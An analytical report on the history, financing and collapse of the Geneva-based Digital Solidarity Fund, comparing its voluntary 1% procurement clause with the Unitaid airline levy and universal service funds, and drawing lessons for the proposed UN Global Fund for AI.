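# The Digital Solidarity Fund and its lessons for funds to build AI capacity

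## How the Digital Solidarity Fund was created

The Digital Solidarity Fund (DSF) was a foundation in Geneva that collected voluntary contributions, chiefly 1% of the value of public technology contracts, and spent them on information technology projects in poor countries. It opened in March 2005, and its secretariat closed in January 2009. It raised about $6.4 million in total, according to *The Status of the Global Digital Solidarity Fund (DSF)* by the South Centre, a Geneva think tank of developing countries. This record is relevant to people planning funds for artificial intelligence because the proposed Global Fund for AI, a UN-backed fund to help countries acquire skills, data and computing power, would also rely on voluntary contributions.

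The DSF's founders wanted to narrow the digital divide, the gap between countries or groups in access to information technology and the ability to use it. In 2001, 22 of every 100 Americans used the internet, compared with one of every 100 Africans, according to *Gap or worlds apart?* (Wade, 2003), a speech by Abdoulaye Wade, then president of Senegal. The UN held a summit on the subject, the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Tunisia had proposed the summit in 1998 at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, according to *Le Sommet mondial sur la société de l'information* (Samassékou, 2005). Diplomats argued over the wording of the summit's texts in a preparatory committee before heads of state met to adopt them. Most of the fund's early history took place in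 or around that committee.

### From a phrase to a fund

The South Centre traces the phrase "digital solidarity" to a 1996 conference in Geneva on new technologies for development in Africa. Its co-chairs were Alpha Konaré, then president of Mali, and Guy-Olivier Segond, who headed the government of the canton of Geneva and later became president of the DSF. Civil society groups took up the idea at a conference in Bamako, Mali's capital, in 2000. African governments officially adopted it in the same city in May 2002, at their regional meeting to prepare for WSIS. ITU's *The Global Digital Solidarity Fund* credits Wade with the concept instead. The two accounts are easy to reconcile, since Wade turned an existing phrase into a proposal that governments had to answer.

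In a speech to the preparatory committee in February 2003, Wade suggested that any country with internet use above a certain level "should engage in a specified, quantified action" for countries below a given level. ITU would set the levels and coordinate the help. He compared the scheme to European monetary convergence, with every country moving inside a band that narrows until the divide disappears, and he wanted states to sign a charter. He did not yet mention a fund. This scheme was much more demanding than anything that followed, because rich countries would have owed something measurable.

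Three months later the fund had appeared. Diallo Iam (2003), writing on behalf of the African regional bureau for the summit, backed a "Fonds de Solidarité Numérique" as Wade had proposed it, with a managing committee drawn half from developing and half from industrialised countries. (Wade himself later gave a different date. In ITU News' *President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal* (2006) he places his proposal in December 2003, but the African paper is from 31 May.)

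Senegal (2003) submitted the formal version on 12 September, just before the committee's third session. It replaced the quantified duty to contribute with voluntary contributions from computer makers, software developers, telecoms operators and anyone else who wished to give. A foundation would manage the money. The UN Secretary-General would appoint its 15-member council, with three members from each region: one for governments, one for business and one for civil society. In the decisive negotiations that followed, Senegal kept the voluntary contributions but lost the fund's formal tie to the UN.

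### The dispute of 2003

Most developing countries supported the proposal, including China and India. The European Union, the United States, Japan, Canada and Switzerland resisted it, some more firmly than others.

The donors' main argument was that they should first find out whether the existing ways of paying for information technology worked, repair them if they did not, and create another fund only if a need remained, as a summit spokesperson explained in the Mail & Guardian's *Funding still a pre-Summit hiccup* (2003). Donors also preferred to stay within the Monterrey Consensus, the 2002 UN agreement on financing development, according to GISWatch's *Innovative financing mechanisms to bridge the digital divide*. Wanjiku's *Digital Solidarity Fund* (2003) reported from Geneva that northern governments thought the fund would further burden citizens who already paid for aid and unfairly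 tax the companies that would contribute. Senegal's adviser Malik Ndiaye replied that nobody would force an unwilling company to pay.

African governments answered that the existing channels were slow, rigid and unlikely to favour technology. In Swissinfo's *Poor countries push for more technology funding* (2003), Senegal's communications minister, Mamadou Diop, said that industrialised states had offered commissions to oversee the distribution of existing funds. He said these commissions might well ignore technology, because many African decision makers had yet to see its uses. His argument implied that African governments, left to set their own priorities within ordinary aid, would often choose something else, which is roughly what the donors suspected too. Diop thought these officials were mistaken, since computers could improve farming and health care. AFP's *Governments fail to rally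 around fund to bridge digital divide* (2003) reported Wade's further argument that the fund would buy its equipment from companies in industrialised countries, so "it's not a unilateral gift".

Swissinfo noted that development aid had shrunk during the 1990s from 0.34% to 0.24% of donors' average gross domestic product. Using existing mechanisms, as the donors wanted, therefore meant taking money from projects such as clinics or wells. Bruno Lanvin, the head of the World Bank's information technology programme, nevertheless sided with the donors and warned that the summit would fail if participants insisted that nothing could happen without additional resources.

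The proposal was also short on detail, and some of its supporters said so. Diana Mercorios of ABANTU, an African development organisation, told Wanjiku that she liked the concept but that nobody had explained how the fund would get money from companies or how it would operate. Senegal's paper supports her criticism. It lists possible donors, but the only inducement it offers them is the prospect of new markets. An official from Mali suggested to Swissinfo that a European buying a mobile phone might choose to add a dollar for the fund. Senegal's paper does not mention the 1% contribution on technology contracts that the fund eventually adopted.

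### A compromise and a task force

The EU and Japan opposed any reference to the fund until 9 December 2003, the day before the summit opened, according to Isis International, a women's organisation that followed the talks. The EU then agreed to mention the fund if it was described as "voluntary". Senegal gave up little by accepting the word, since its own September paper already spoke of voluntary contributions, but it did not get a decision by the summit to create the fund. In the Declaration of Principles, governments only recognised the will "expressed on the one hand by some" to create a voluntary fund, and by others to study existing mechanisms and the fund's feasibility.

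Governments agreed in WSIS's *Plan of Action* (2003) that a task force under the UN Secretary-General would review the existing ways of financing information technology by the end of 2004. The second half of the summit would then consider improvements, including the "creation of a voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund". The Swiss negotiator Marc Furrer told AFP that some countries wanted to create the fund and the others "must at least study" it. African states were free to go ahead in the meantime. In the Mail & Guardian's *Africa wants more than IT promises* (2003), Mamadou Diallo Iam, who led the African group in the talks, called the result "a tenuous compromise between two irreconcilable positions".

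The Task Force on Financial Mechanisms, which the UN Development Programme led with the World Bank and others, first met in New York in October 2004. In its record of that meeting, the task force acknowledged that the proposal for the fund had been a "motivating factor" for its work, but its members decided early on to set out options rather than give a "black and white response" (Task Force on Financial Mechanisms, 2004). They disagreed about whether information technology needed a dedicated global fund of any sort.

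The final report of the Task Force on Financial Mechanisms (2005) partly supported each camp. It found that private investors had become the main source of money for telecoms networks since the early 1990s, that they had put tens of billions of dollars into developing countries, and that donors and development banks had largely stopped paying for infrastructure in response. It also found that the existing mechanisms were extensive and that most developing countries had not yet fully benefited from them. These findings supported the donors' case. But the task force also listed areas that public and private money had neglected and that the market was not going to fund: remote rural districts, cross-border networks, broadband, small island states, local content, and above all training, especially for regulators and other public employees. It judged that most governments would need substantial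 increases in funding to train their officials properly.

By then the DSF existed on paper, but the task force wrote that the fund was not yet operating and that the group was therefore "not in a position to assess its role". Donors had declined to back a fund until someone had studied it, but the task force that was to study it would not judge a fund that had not started. Roberto Bissio of the Third World Institute in Uruguay told Capdevila (2005), in *Communications*, that the group had limited itself to existing formulas and so "failed to fulfil its mandate".

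Some of the blame lay with the Brazilian and Senegalese governments. The task force had about two months to do its work, and William Currie, a member from the Association for Progressive Communications, said in ALAI's *WSIS* (2005) that the two governments had brought it no sustained arguments or data for a full international fund, although Senegal had been a chief proponent.

### Cities and Senegal go ahead

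On 4 and 5 December 2003, days before the Geneva summit, mayors and other local leaders held their own meeting on the information society in Lyon. Wade presented the fund there and the cities adopted it immediately, according to Kapya and Jaston in *Evolution of the Global Digital Solidarity Fund (DSF)*. On 12 December, the last day of the summit, the mayors of Geneva and Lyon, the president of the Italian province of Turin, and Wade formed a committee and created the DSF themselves.

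ITU lists the founding gifts as $395,000 from the city of Geneva, €368,000 from Lyon and $500,000 from Senegal, about €1 million in all. The Mail & Guardian's *African project gets one million Euros at Summit* (2003) puts Lyon's gift at €300,000, which still gives a total of roughly €1 million. Senegal was thus the largest founding donor, ahead of two wealthy European cities. The Swiss federal government had opposed the fund, but the city of Geneva could still contribute because local governments needed nobody's consent to make a gift. "We cannot wait for state leaders to agree on things before action starts happening," Diop, the Senegalese minister, told the Mail & Guardian.

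Cities and one African state had set up the fund, so it had no claim on the budgets of the governments that had refused it. The Mail & Guardian's report mentions a hope that the UN would contribute money.

### What governments agreed to in 2005

The preparatory committee discussed the fund again in Geneva between 17 and 25 February 2005, a few weeks before the DSF's inauguration. Its draft paragraph said that governments would "welcome/support" the creation of the fund, with the choice of verb still to be settled. WSIS's *Compilation of Comments on Chapter Two of the Operational Part (Financial Mechanisms)* (2005) lists the competing amendments. The African Group wanted "welcome and support", plus a new paragraph recommending that governments, companies, civil society and local authorities all support the fund. The business delegation wanted only to "acknowledge" it. Colombia asked for more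 detail on how the fund would function, and the United States and the EU reserved their comments.

Ghana and the EU then worked out a compromise in which governments would "welcome" a fund that, according to ALAI, local governments rather than states had set up. The G8, a group of large industrial powers, still refused to commit new money. UN News' *Preparations for UN information summit move ahead with agreement on development fund* presented the outcome as a step towards the fund's creation, and the South Centre calls it a unanimous endorsement by all UN member states. It was unanimous, but governments endorsed little, as a comparison of the draft with the text they adopted in Tunis that November shows.

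| | Draft, 19 February 2005 | Tunis Agenda, paragraph 28 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments' attitude | "welcome/support the creation of" the fund | "welcome" the fund "established in Geneva" |
| Source of money | "new sources" of solidarity finance | "new voluntary sources" of solidarity finance |
| Participation | no wording | "open to interested stakeholders" |
| Call on others to support it | in the African Group's amendment | none |

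The final text, in WSIS's *Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), drops the words "support" and "creation", the second of which might have suggested that governments were creating the fund. Instead, governments welcome a fund that already exists in Geneva. The draft already called the fund voluntary, and the final text also describes its sources of money as voluntary. The paragraph's last sentence says the DSF is to complement existing mechanisms, which "should continue to be fully utilized" to pay for new infrastructure. This was the donors' position in 2003. Governments do not promise a sum in the paragraph, and they give the UN neither a seat on the fund's board nor a duty to oversee it. The DSF was a foundation under Swiss law, and the Swiss Confederation supervised it.

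Heads of government had gone slightly further at the UN General Assembly in September 2005, where they welcomed the fund's establishment. They also agreed to "encourage voluntary contributions to its financing" (quoted in Kapya and Jaston), but never collectively gave the fund more support than that.

WSIS therefore did not set up the DSF. The fund's founders met at the summit and created it themselves because the summit would not. Respectable sources have credited the summit since the beginning. On the day after the Geneva summit, the Mail & Guardian's *African leaders declare International Day of Digital Solidarity* (2003) reported that African leaders were celebrating a world consensus to adopt the fund. In March 2005, UN News' *Fund for community computer projects launched in Geneva* described the fund as one of the summit's results.

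President Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria, then chairman of the African Union, presided over the fund's inauguration in Geneva on 14 March 2005. ITU records pledges during and after the ceremony from African governments, European cities and regions, and the intergovernmental agency of French-speaking countries. France, which pledged €300,000, was the only G8 government among them. Eight months later, on the opening day of the Tunis summit, Wade and Obasanjo launched a public appeal for more contributions with the support of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan. Sandrasagra (2005) reported in *WSIS* that few people attended.

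## How the 1% contribution worked and what it raised

Gifts paid for the DSF's start, but Guy-Olivier Segond, its president, presented the 1% contribution on technology contracts as the basis of its finances. ITU calls this contribution the "Geneva Principle". The city of Geneva began applying it on 1 January 2005, ten weeks before the fund's inauguration.

### From tender to payment

A city, ministry or company that wanted computers or software would put a "digital solidarity clause" in its call for tenders, and suppliers accepted the clause by bidding. The winning supplier then owed the DSF 1% of the contract's total value, or €10,000 on a €1 million contract. In return, it could use a "Digital Solidarity" label.

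The scheme was voluntary for buyers, and the contribution applied only when a buyer chose to write the clause into a tender. The supplier could then avoid it only by giving up the contract. Reporters sometimes misunderstood this. Swissinfo's *Support grows for cyber solidarity*, an article on the inauguration, described a 1% tax on sales of information technology in Europe, including mobile phones.

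The founders wanted suppliers to pay the 1% contribution out of their profit margins. A supplier with a 5% margin earns €50,000 on a €1 million contract, so the contribution would take a fifth of its profit. The supplier has a reason to raise its price instead, and competition would do little to prevent this, since every bidder for the contract faces the same 1%. If it charged about €1,010,100, it would keep €1 million after paying the fund, and the buyer would in effect have paid the contribution. It is not known whether Geneva's suppliers did this.

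Equal treatment of bidders was also the scheme's main legal defence. Segond argued in Tunis (*De la fracture numérique à la solidarité numérique*, 2005) that the clause did not distort competition, because the buyer announced it at the start of the tender and nobody could negotiate over it. This is a fair answer to a supplier who complains that the clause favours a rival, but it does not explain what a payment to a Geneva foundation has to do with supplying a city's computers. Procurement law did not stop Geneva from using the clause, and neither ITU nor the South Centre mentions a legal challenge. Legal doubts may have put off some cautious buyers, but there is no evidence that they did.

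The label was a weak incentive. It was worth something to a supplier only if customers recognised it, and few would have seen it unless many buyers had adopted the clause. It also rewarded the supplier, which had to pay anyway once it had won the contract, rather than the buyer, which chose whether to adopt the clause.

### Why most buyers could stay out

Segond called the contribution "neither a tax nor a gift" but an investment in the markets of the future. Even if the fund's projects did create new customers for computers in Africa, those customers would buy from whichever company had the best offer, including companies that had never paid the fund anything. A supplier that contributed €10,000 would therefore bear the whole cost but get only a tiny part of the benefit, while suppliers that contributed nothing would benefit just as much. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Each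 company does better by leaving the others to pay, so too little money comes in, even though everyone may be better off if everyone pays.

The clause solved this problem among bidders for a single contract, since none could win without accepting it, but not among buyers. Each city or ministry had to opt in separately, the benefits went to people elsewhere, and nobody penalised those who stayed out. The South Centre attributes the fund's failure partly to the "unsystematic and non-binding nature" of the mechanism and to the absence of most northern countries, which bought the most technology.

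Several governments gave the fund money they could have kept, so free riding can't be the full explanation. They mostly gave fixed sums. The usual gift was €300,000, which is what the 1% clause would raise on €30 million of purchases. A donor knows the cost of a gift in advance and pays it once, while a buyer that adopts the clause accepts it for every later contract.

ITU names only two authorities that had taken up the clause by late 2005. Geneva was applying it, and Delémont, a small Swiss town, had promised to. Swissinfo reported that about 200 cities and towns in more than 100 countries backed the fund, but they did not have to pay anything to do so. ITU does not name any national government that adopted the clause. France's foreign minister, Michel Barnier, called the idea "fair and brilliant", and his government donated to the fund.

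Others may have joined after 2005, though probably not many. According to the UN official Charles Geiger, in *Digital Solidarity Fund in risk of disappearing* (2009), the fund's secretariat spent heavily on publicising the 1% contribution, "but without big success".

### What came in

Estimates of the total raised differ. The South Centre gives $6.4 million, a figure GISWatch repeats as something "said" of the fund. Daniel Pimienta, who represented Latin American and Caribbean civil society on the DSF's board, gave a figure of about €6 million, then worth nearly $8 million, in the message to which Geiger was replying. Pimienta was closer to the accounts, but he was writing to ask for an audit that had not yet happened.

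Neither estimate separates the clause's income from gifts. ITU's list of donors makes a rough separation possible.

| Gifts and pledges listed by ITU, 2003–2005 | Approximate amount |
| --- | --- |
| Founding gifts (Geneva, Lyon, Senegal) | €1.0 million |
| Nigeria, Algeria, Morocco, Equatorial Guinea, Kenya, Ghana | €2.1 million |
| France, Paris, Lille, Rhône-Alpes, Piedmont, the Basque region | €1.8 million |
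| Intergovernmental agency of French-speaking countries | €0.3 million |
| Total | €5.2 million |

(ITU's wording leaves it unclear whether seven of these donors pledged €300,000 each or €300,000 between them. The table assumes each. On the other reading, the total is about €3.4 million.)

If the donors paid what they had pledged, their money accounts for nearly all of the DSF's income. Pimienta's total of €6 million would then leave about €800,000 for the clause and all gifts after 2005 combined. Even if the clause had raised all of that, it would represent only €80 million of purchases. Some donors may not have paid, in which case the clause could have raised more. But even if it had raised the whole $6.4 million, which the founding gifts rule out, participating buyers would have spent only $640 million on technology in nearly four years.

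African governments account for almost half of the money in the table, including Senegal's founding gift. This fits Pimienta's remark that a "substantial part" of the total came from developing countries. The founders had designed the 1% contribution to draw money from the places that bought the most technology, but the fund relied heavily on the governments of the countries it was supposed to help.

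### The charge on airline tickets

Other schemes have raised far more from small shares of many transactions. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests donating 0.01–0.05% of technology transactions, an idea inspired by two of these schemes: the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid and the telecoms industry's universal service funds. Both schemes rely on compulsory charges rather than donations.

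Unitaid is an agency that works to make treatments and tests for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria cheaper and easier to get. Brazil, Chile, France, Norway and the United Kingdom launched it in September 2006, and the World Health Organization hosts it. National governments impose the ticket charge and decide how much of the money to pass on, because Unitaid cannot tax anyone itself, although the United Nations describes Unitaid as having implemented the charge. The UN says the charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006.

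France did most of this. From July 2006, passengers boarding in France paid €1 to €10 on European flights and €4 to €40 on long-haul flights, depending on the class of travel, according to the Leading Group's *Information sheet on the airline-ticket levy* (2023). Passengers changing planes were exempt. The Brookings Institution (2016) noted that the government added the levy to an existing civil aviation tax, so it did not need a new way to collect the money. The aviation authority passed the proceeds to a special development account outside the general budget. At first, 90% went from there to Unitaid and 10% to a vaccine finance scheme.

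The levy raised between €162 million and €175 million a year, or about as much every two weeks as the DSF raised in its lifetime. For the 1% contribution to match even the lower figure, participating buyers would have had to spend €16 billion a year on technology. France supported both schemes. It imposed the levy the year after its pledge to the DSF, and the levy raised more than 500 times the pledged amount each year.

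Airlines had little reason to oppose the levy, since no competitor flying from the same airport could escape it. The Leading Group cites a 2009 French government assessment that found no apparent effect on air traffic and no major objections from carriers once the levy was in place. France's Court of Audit reached a similar conclusion in 2010. Unitaid also pointed out that France was still the world's most visited country in 2011, but this is weak evidence about the effect of a charge of a few euros, because tourists have so many reasons to visit France.

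The free-rider problem recurred among governments. No country had to adopt a levy, and most that promised one were slow or never did. Despite its headline, AviationPros' *19 Countries Adopt Airline Tax to Help Fight AIDS, TB* reported in 2006 that only France, Brazil, Chile and Gabon had begun to charge it. The Leading Group's later list has nine countries: France, Cameroon, Chile, the Republic of the Congo, Madagascar, Mali, Mauritius, Niger and South Korea. Gabon is not on it. Brazil pays an amount from its budget based on what a levy would have raised, and Norway allocates part of a carbon tax. Most rich countries never introduced a ticket levy for Unitaid.

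Unitaid therefore depended on one government. The Leading Group puts France's share of its resources at almost 60%, on data up to 2012. *Global Solidarity Levies in Real Life* (2025), by the advocacy group Friends of the Global Fund Europe, states that French levies supplied 47% of Unitaid's revenue through 2024. But its own chart shows $2.85 billion from French levies and $1.4 billion from all other donors, which makes the French share 67%. The group also gives the French total as €2 billion, and dividing that by the chart's overall $4.25 billion gives 47%, so the lower figure may come from dividing euros by dollars. Two-thirds looks like the better estimate, though it may include some money from France's tax on share purchases, which has fed the same development account since 2012.

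In 2025, the French parliament raised the ticket tax to as much as €40 in economy class and €120 in business class, and stopped reserving a fixed part of the proceeds for development. All the proceeds now go into the general budget, where Unitaid competes with domestic spending. By July 2026, Unitaid expected to raise $140 million for the year against a target of $300 million, as France, the United Kingdom and other donors cut their contributions, according to Health Policy Watch's *Unitaid’s Opaque Leadership Search Advances Amid Plunging Budgets, Calls for Reform*.

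This was always possible, because the law bound passengers but not the French state. Unitaid's *Audited financial statements* (2025) still classify its operating revenue as "voluntary contributions". Carter (2015) had warned in *Micro levies for global public goods* that such small levies remain vulnerable to domestic political will.

### Universal service funds

Governments began setting up universal service funds when they opened their telecoms industries to competition. Operators licensed to serve profitable areas pay a small share of their revenue into a national fund, which subsidises service in places, mostly rural, where it would otherwise lose money. According to GISWatch, the United States created the first such fund under its 1996 Telecommunications Act.

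These funds largely remove the free-rider problem among companies, because operators and their competitors all have to pay. But GISWatch reports that the funds have often failed to spend all their money, or have spent it inefficiently on services that few people used. Many operators find remote areas unprofitable even with a subsidy. In 2022 a UN task force on development finance considered whether some countries should close funds that were too difficult to fix. Only about 42% of ITU's member states reported having such a fund in 2021, so many governments have not adopted this kind of compulsory contribution either.

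These funds also have an easier political task than the DSF had. A government charges companies in its own market and spends the money on its own voters, whereas the DSF asked a Swiss town to collect money for Burkina Faso.

### How much compulsion explains

The ticket levy raised far more because it was compulsory, since it is hard to imagine passengers volunteering €160 million a year. But it also had other advantages over the 1% contribution. It applied to a huge number of transactions from the first day, an existing tax authority could collect it, and its cause was easier to explain. Unitaid could tell passengers that each ticket paid for a week's treatment for a child with HIV.

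The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria shows that a fund can raise enormous sums voluntarily, without relying on a levy, if rich governments want it to succeed. It has received almost $79 billion, of which French levies supplied about 6%, according to figures from Friends of the Global Fund Europe. Nearly all the rest came from government budgets and private donors, and no international law required these contributions.

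That might be a fact about epidemics more than about funds, but the DSF's own field has a smaller example. The World Bank coordinates the Digital Development Partnership, which pays for research and technical advice on digital projects and helps them find finance. GISWatch reports that donors have given it $50 million since 2017, about eight times what the DSF is said to have raised. Most of the partnership's money came from the aid budgets of northern governments.

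## How the fund was run and why it closed

Because the DSF was a Swiss foundation rather than an intergovernmental fund, it did not need the consent of the governments that had refused to create it. Federal supervisors check that a foundation spends its assets on its stated purpose, but they don't assess the quality of its strategy.

The fund's website, reproduced in *Global Digital Solidarity Fund* (2007), advertised a "new international governance", meaning a board with members from the public sector, the private sector and civil society. A paid secretariat in a Geneva villa did the daily work.

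Two days before the inauguration in March 2005, the fund's vice-president, Amadou Top, briefed civil society groups at the villa. Nnenna (2005), who had convened the meeting and sat on the fund's board, recorded his remarks in *Digital Solidarity Report*. Top described the DSF as a global fund and "not an African Fund". He expected that working with cities would let it avoid the heaviness of state systems, and he promised to put the accounts online so the public could monitor them. He also said that the UN task force had validated the fund, although the task force had declined to assess it.

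Nnenna lists 18 founding members: seven states, ten cities and regions, and the organisation of French-speaking countries. The number soon rose to 21 or 22. None of the 18 was a company or civil society group, although business and civil society had seats on the board.

### What the money paid for

The fund's rules allotted 60% of its money to the least developed countries (the UN's category for the poorest), 30% to other developing countries, and 10% to developed countries and those in transition, according to the South Centre. Health and education had priority. Even if all of the $6.4 million had gone to projects, the roughly fifty least developed countries would have shared about $3.8 million, an average of less than $80,000 each over nearly four years.

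Segond, the fund's president, set demanding conditions. Projects had to meet a community's real needs, fit into national policy and be easy to copy elsewhere. Public authorities, companies and civil society had to work on them together, and the partners had to make the fund's support traceable. Women's organisations got preference. These conditions are sensible, but checking that a project meets them takes about as much work for a small grant as for a large one, and the DSF could only afford small grants.

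In November 2005, Segond reported that the fund was supporting eight projects. One was to rebuild the municipal computer systems of Banda Aceh, the Indonesian city that the 2004 tsunami had destroyed. The other seven provided telemedicine (remote medical advice or care) and distance teaching in Burundi and Burkina Faso. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) counted about 111 projects in the fund's showcase at the Tunis summit that week. The fund can't have paid for most of these, because Segond told the summit that the fund was only beginning to finance its first projects.

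The fund's most ambitious plan was for 1,000 telemedicine units across Africa. Digital Health's *Geneva boosts telemedicine in Francophone Africa* reported that the fund had started demonstrations at three sites and would seek the rest of the money at a conference in Lyon that November. Antoine Geissbühler of Geneva University Hospitals, who directed a telemedicine network whose partners included the fund, said, "The true test will be in November." There is no evidence that the programme got beyond the demonstrations.

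There is even less evidence about reused computers. The South Centre lists a programme called E-Collect, which was to supply second-hand computers for education and training, but does not say how many were delivered. Wade said in Nouvelles de l'UIT's *Président Abdoulaye Wade du Sénégal* (2006) that the mayor of Besançon and the head of the insurer AXA had given him 30,000 computers to recondition. But he intended them for a digital solidarity network he was building in Senegal, so they were not a result of the fund.

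The fund's best-documented results concern electronic waste. In 2007 it began studying the problem in Africa with the computer company Hewlett-Packard and Empa, a Swiss federal materials laboratory. The three partners supported studies of Kenya (KICTANet's *E-waste Management in Kenya*, 2008) and Morocco. They estimated that computers alone produced 13,500 tonnes of waste a year in Morocco and about 3,000 in Kenya, according to *Blueprint to process e-waste in Africa developed*. In 2008 the partners also started a pilot recycling facility in Cape Town, which had processed around 60 tonnes when they announced their findings.

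Mathias Schluep, the project manager, told Empa that the work had "created a channel to full employment for creative minds in the informal sector". That is a large claim for a project that handled 60 tonnes of waste, about 2% of what Kenya's computers produced in a year. Still, the studies and the facility existed, unlike most of the 1,000 telemedicine units. The fund shared the credit with a large company and a public laboratory, and its share of the cost is unclear.

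### The crisis of 2008 and 2009

Most of the evidence about the fund's last months comes from Daniel Pimienta, the board member whose message of 13 April 2009 Geiger answered. Pimienta was not neutral, because he wanted to save the fund and its principles, but he had followed the board's debates firsthand.

By Pimienta's account, the crisis began after the fund changed presidents. The new president, whom he does not name, and Wade, speaking as the fund's "historical father", made coordinated complaints about the general secretary's management. They also disagreed with the secretariat about strategy. They did not believe the 1% contribution could work, and wanted to move the fund to Africa and turn it into an organisation that managed technology projects there. In 2005 Top had promised a global fund that would raise money in a new way. Their plan would have given up both ambitions, and Pimienta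 does not mention where the money for the African projects was to come from.

The Lyon conference took place on 24 November 2008, two months after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, which made it a bad time to ask for money. French President Nicolas Sarkozy had called it at Wade's suggestion, and the organisers expected nearly 300 dignitaries, including several heads of state and government, according to *Conférence de Lyon* (2008), an announcement by the company Telemedia Group of its own programme for migrants. The fund's general assembly met there the next day. Pimienta called the meeting "stormy", and it ended without agreement on what to do next.

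On 13 January 2009, the French government assured a member of parliament that France "actively supports" the fund, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 27483*. It did not mention a sum. (The member had asked in July, so officials may have drafted the sentence before the crisis.)

Pimienta described the extraordinary assembly held in Bamako on 27 January as "more confused than stormy". It decided that independent auditors should examine the fund's strategy and finances. A last assembly, to be held before 27 May, would read their findings and decide whether Wade should take over the management. The Bamako assembly put Wade in charge of the fund until then and asked him to hire the auditors.

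This was a poor way to get an independent audit. Wade had complained about the secretariat and wanted to replace its management, which a damning report would have helped him do. Even if he chose the auditors fairly, the secretariat could have dismissed their findings. The intergovernmental agency of French-speaking countries, also a founding member, had offered to commission the audit instead, and it was not bidding to run the fund.

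By April the audit had apparently not begun. Pimienta reported that the fund had enough cash to last until the final assembly "but no more", and he feared it would fade out without a decision. He asked civil society groups to press for a UN body, such as ITU or the UN Development Programme, to take over and audit the fund, though he doubted any such body was eager to.

Sources disagree about when the fund closed. The South Centre, citing an online petition to save the fund, says the secretariat officially ended its operations on 26 January 2009, the day before the Bamako assembly met to discuss the fund's future. Eleven weeks later, Pimienta still described a fund with some cash and an assembly to hold. On 28 October 2009, a post on the Atelier des médias, a website of the French broadcaster RFI, reported the fund's dissolution for mismanagement. The South Centre and the post could both be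 right if the office closed in January and the foundation was legally dissolved months later. The January date is less reliable because it rests on a petition.

### Money, costs or management

In a 2017 paper for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, David Kapya and Lameck Jaston blamed a lack of northern support and the non-binding clause. They state in their slides that the views are their own, and they do not discuss how the secretariat spent its money. Their slides list the African Union, the European Union and a further 150 states as political supporters of the fund, which makes its income look even smaller. Swissinfo reported that even the Swiss government, which supervised the fund, had not decided whether to contribute when the fund opened.

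Geiger, writing from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, blamed costs. He thought one of the main mistakes was creating a private foundation in Geneva, where the fund had to pay Swiss salaries in Swiss francs. He said the secretariat had also spent a lot on administration and promotion, but he gave no figures. He began his message by insisting that WSIS had not created the DSF, so he had some interest in blaming the failure on decisions by the fund's founders. But he was surely right that Geneva was an expensive place to run a small fund for poor countries.

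Others alleged mismanagement. Apart from the post on RFI's website, the harshest verdict is from the journalist Cyrus Farivar, who called the fund "woefully wasteful, or at least grossly mismanaged" in his book *The Internet of Elsewhere* (2011). Wade and the new president had made similar complaints while the fund was still running, but they also wanted to change who ran it. Neither Pimienta nor Geiger accused anyone of theft. The charge of mismanagement may be true, but the public evidence for it is thin. No audit findings have come to light, the secretariat's side of the story is missing, and the accounts that Top promised to put online do not seem to be there now.

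These explanations mostly fit together. Pimienta's total of €6 million works out at about €1.5 million a year. If the secretariat had, for illustration, five staff who each cost €100,000 a year including office space, it would have used a third of the fund's income. With an income of €15 million a year, the same office would have used about 3%, and Swiss salaries would probably not have drawn complaints. To reduce the share to 10%, the fund would have needed €5 million a year, which the 1% clause would raise on €500 million of purchases.

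The cost of promotion also depended on how the fund raised money, because the secretariat had to persuade each buyer separately. If many had agreed, the promotion would have looked like a good investment.

Donors were unlikely to cover the gap. When Geiger suggested replacing the DSF with a network of civil society groups, another subscriber to the mailing list warned him that funders mostly want to pay for one-off projects and rarely for overheads. The DSF had the same difficulty. It needed a reliable income for its staff, which the 1% contribution did not provide.

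Poor results could then have put off donors. This seems likely for the later years, and the unfunded telemedicine plan is consistent with it. But the shortage of income began before the fund had any results to judge. Most northern governments had stayed out by 2005, and buyers were already ignoring the clause. A cheaper office in Dakar or Bamako would have made the €6 million last longer and left more for projects, but it would not have given a German or American ministry a reason to adopt the clause.

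So the South Centre's account better explains why the fund stayed small. Geiger's may better explain why it achieved so little with the money it received, but this depends on how the secretariat divided its spending, and he gave no figures for that.

Annual accounts could largely settle the matter if they listed salaries, promotion and project grants separately, and distinguished the clause's income from gifts that donors had actually paid. If most of the money reached projects and donors still stopped giving, administrative costs were a minor cause. If salaries and promotion took most of it while gifts were still arriving, Geiger's criticism is much stronger. High overhead alone would not prove mismanagement, because the board may have knowingly approved it. Auditors would need the contracts and the board's minutes to see who authorised the spending and what the fund got in return. Swiss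 foundations under federal supervision ordinarily send their annual accounts to the supervisor, so the federal authorities are probably the best place to look for them.

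## How the precedent applies to the proposed Global Fund for AI

The Global Fund for AI is a UN proposal for a fund, financed by voluntary contributions, that would help the countries with the least AI capacity acquire skills, data, models and compute. It was still a proposal in late November 2026, and no government or company appears to have announced a pledge.

### What governments have decided

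The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts formed in October 2023, recommended the fund in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The fund was meant "to put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country would have at least enough capacity to adapt models to its own needs and take part in international work on AI. The group found that no existing fund had the scale and mandate to pay for this.

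Governments responded cautiously and did not agree to create a fund. In the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, they asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the recommendation into account, as the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* records. Governments had responded similarly to Senegal's proposal in 2003, when they asked a task force to review existing finance. The task force declined to take a position on the DSF, but Secretary-General António Guterres supported a fund for AI.

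Guterres presented his options in a United Nations report in July 2025. He suggested an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion, which would move a group of countries from the lowest of five tiers of AI capacity to the next within two to four years. Countries in the lowest tier have unreliable internet and electricity, very few experts, and usually no national AI strategy. Those in the next tier have some compute in universities or government institutions and are trying out AI in areas such as health and farming.

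Guterres then told governments that he would soon begin consultations on establishing the fund, according to a United Nations transcript. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, delivered in New Delhi on 18 February 2026, he set the target at $3 billion, the top of his earlier range. He said that the General Assembly had "encouraged" his call for a fund, which overstates its request for financing options.

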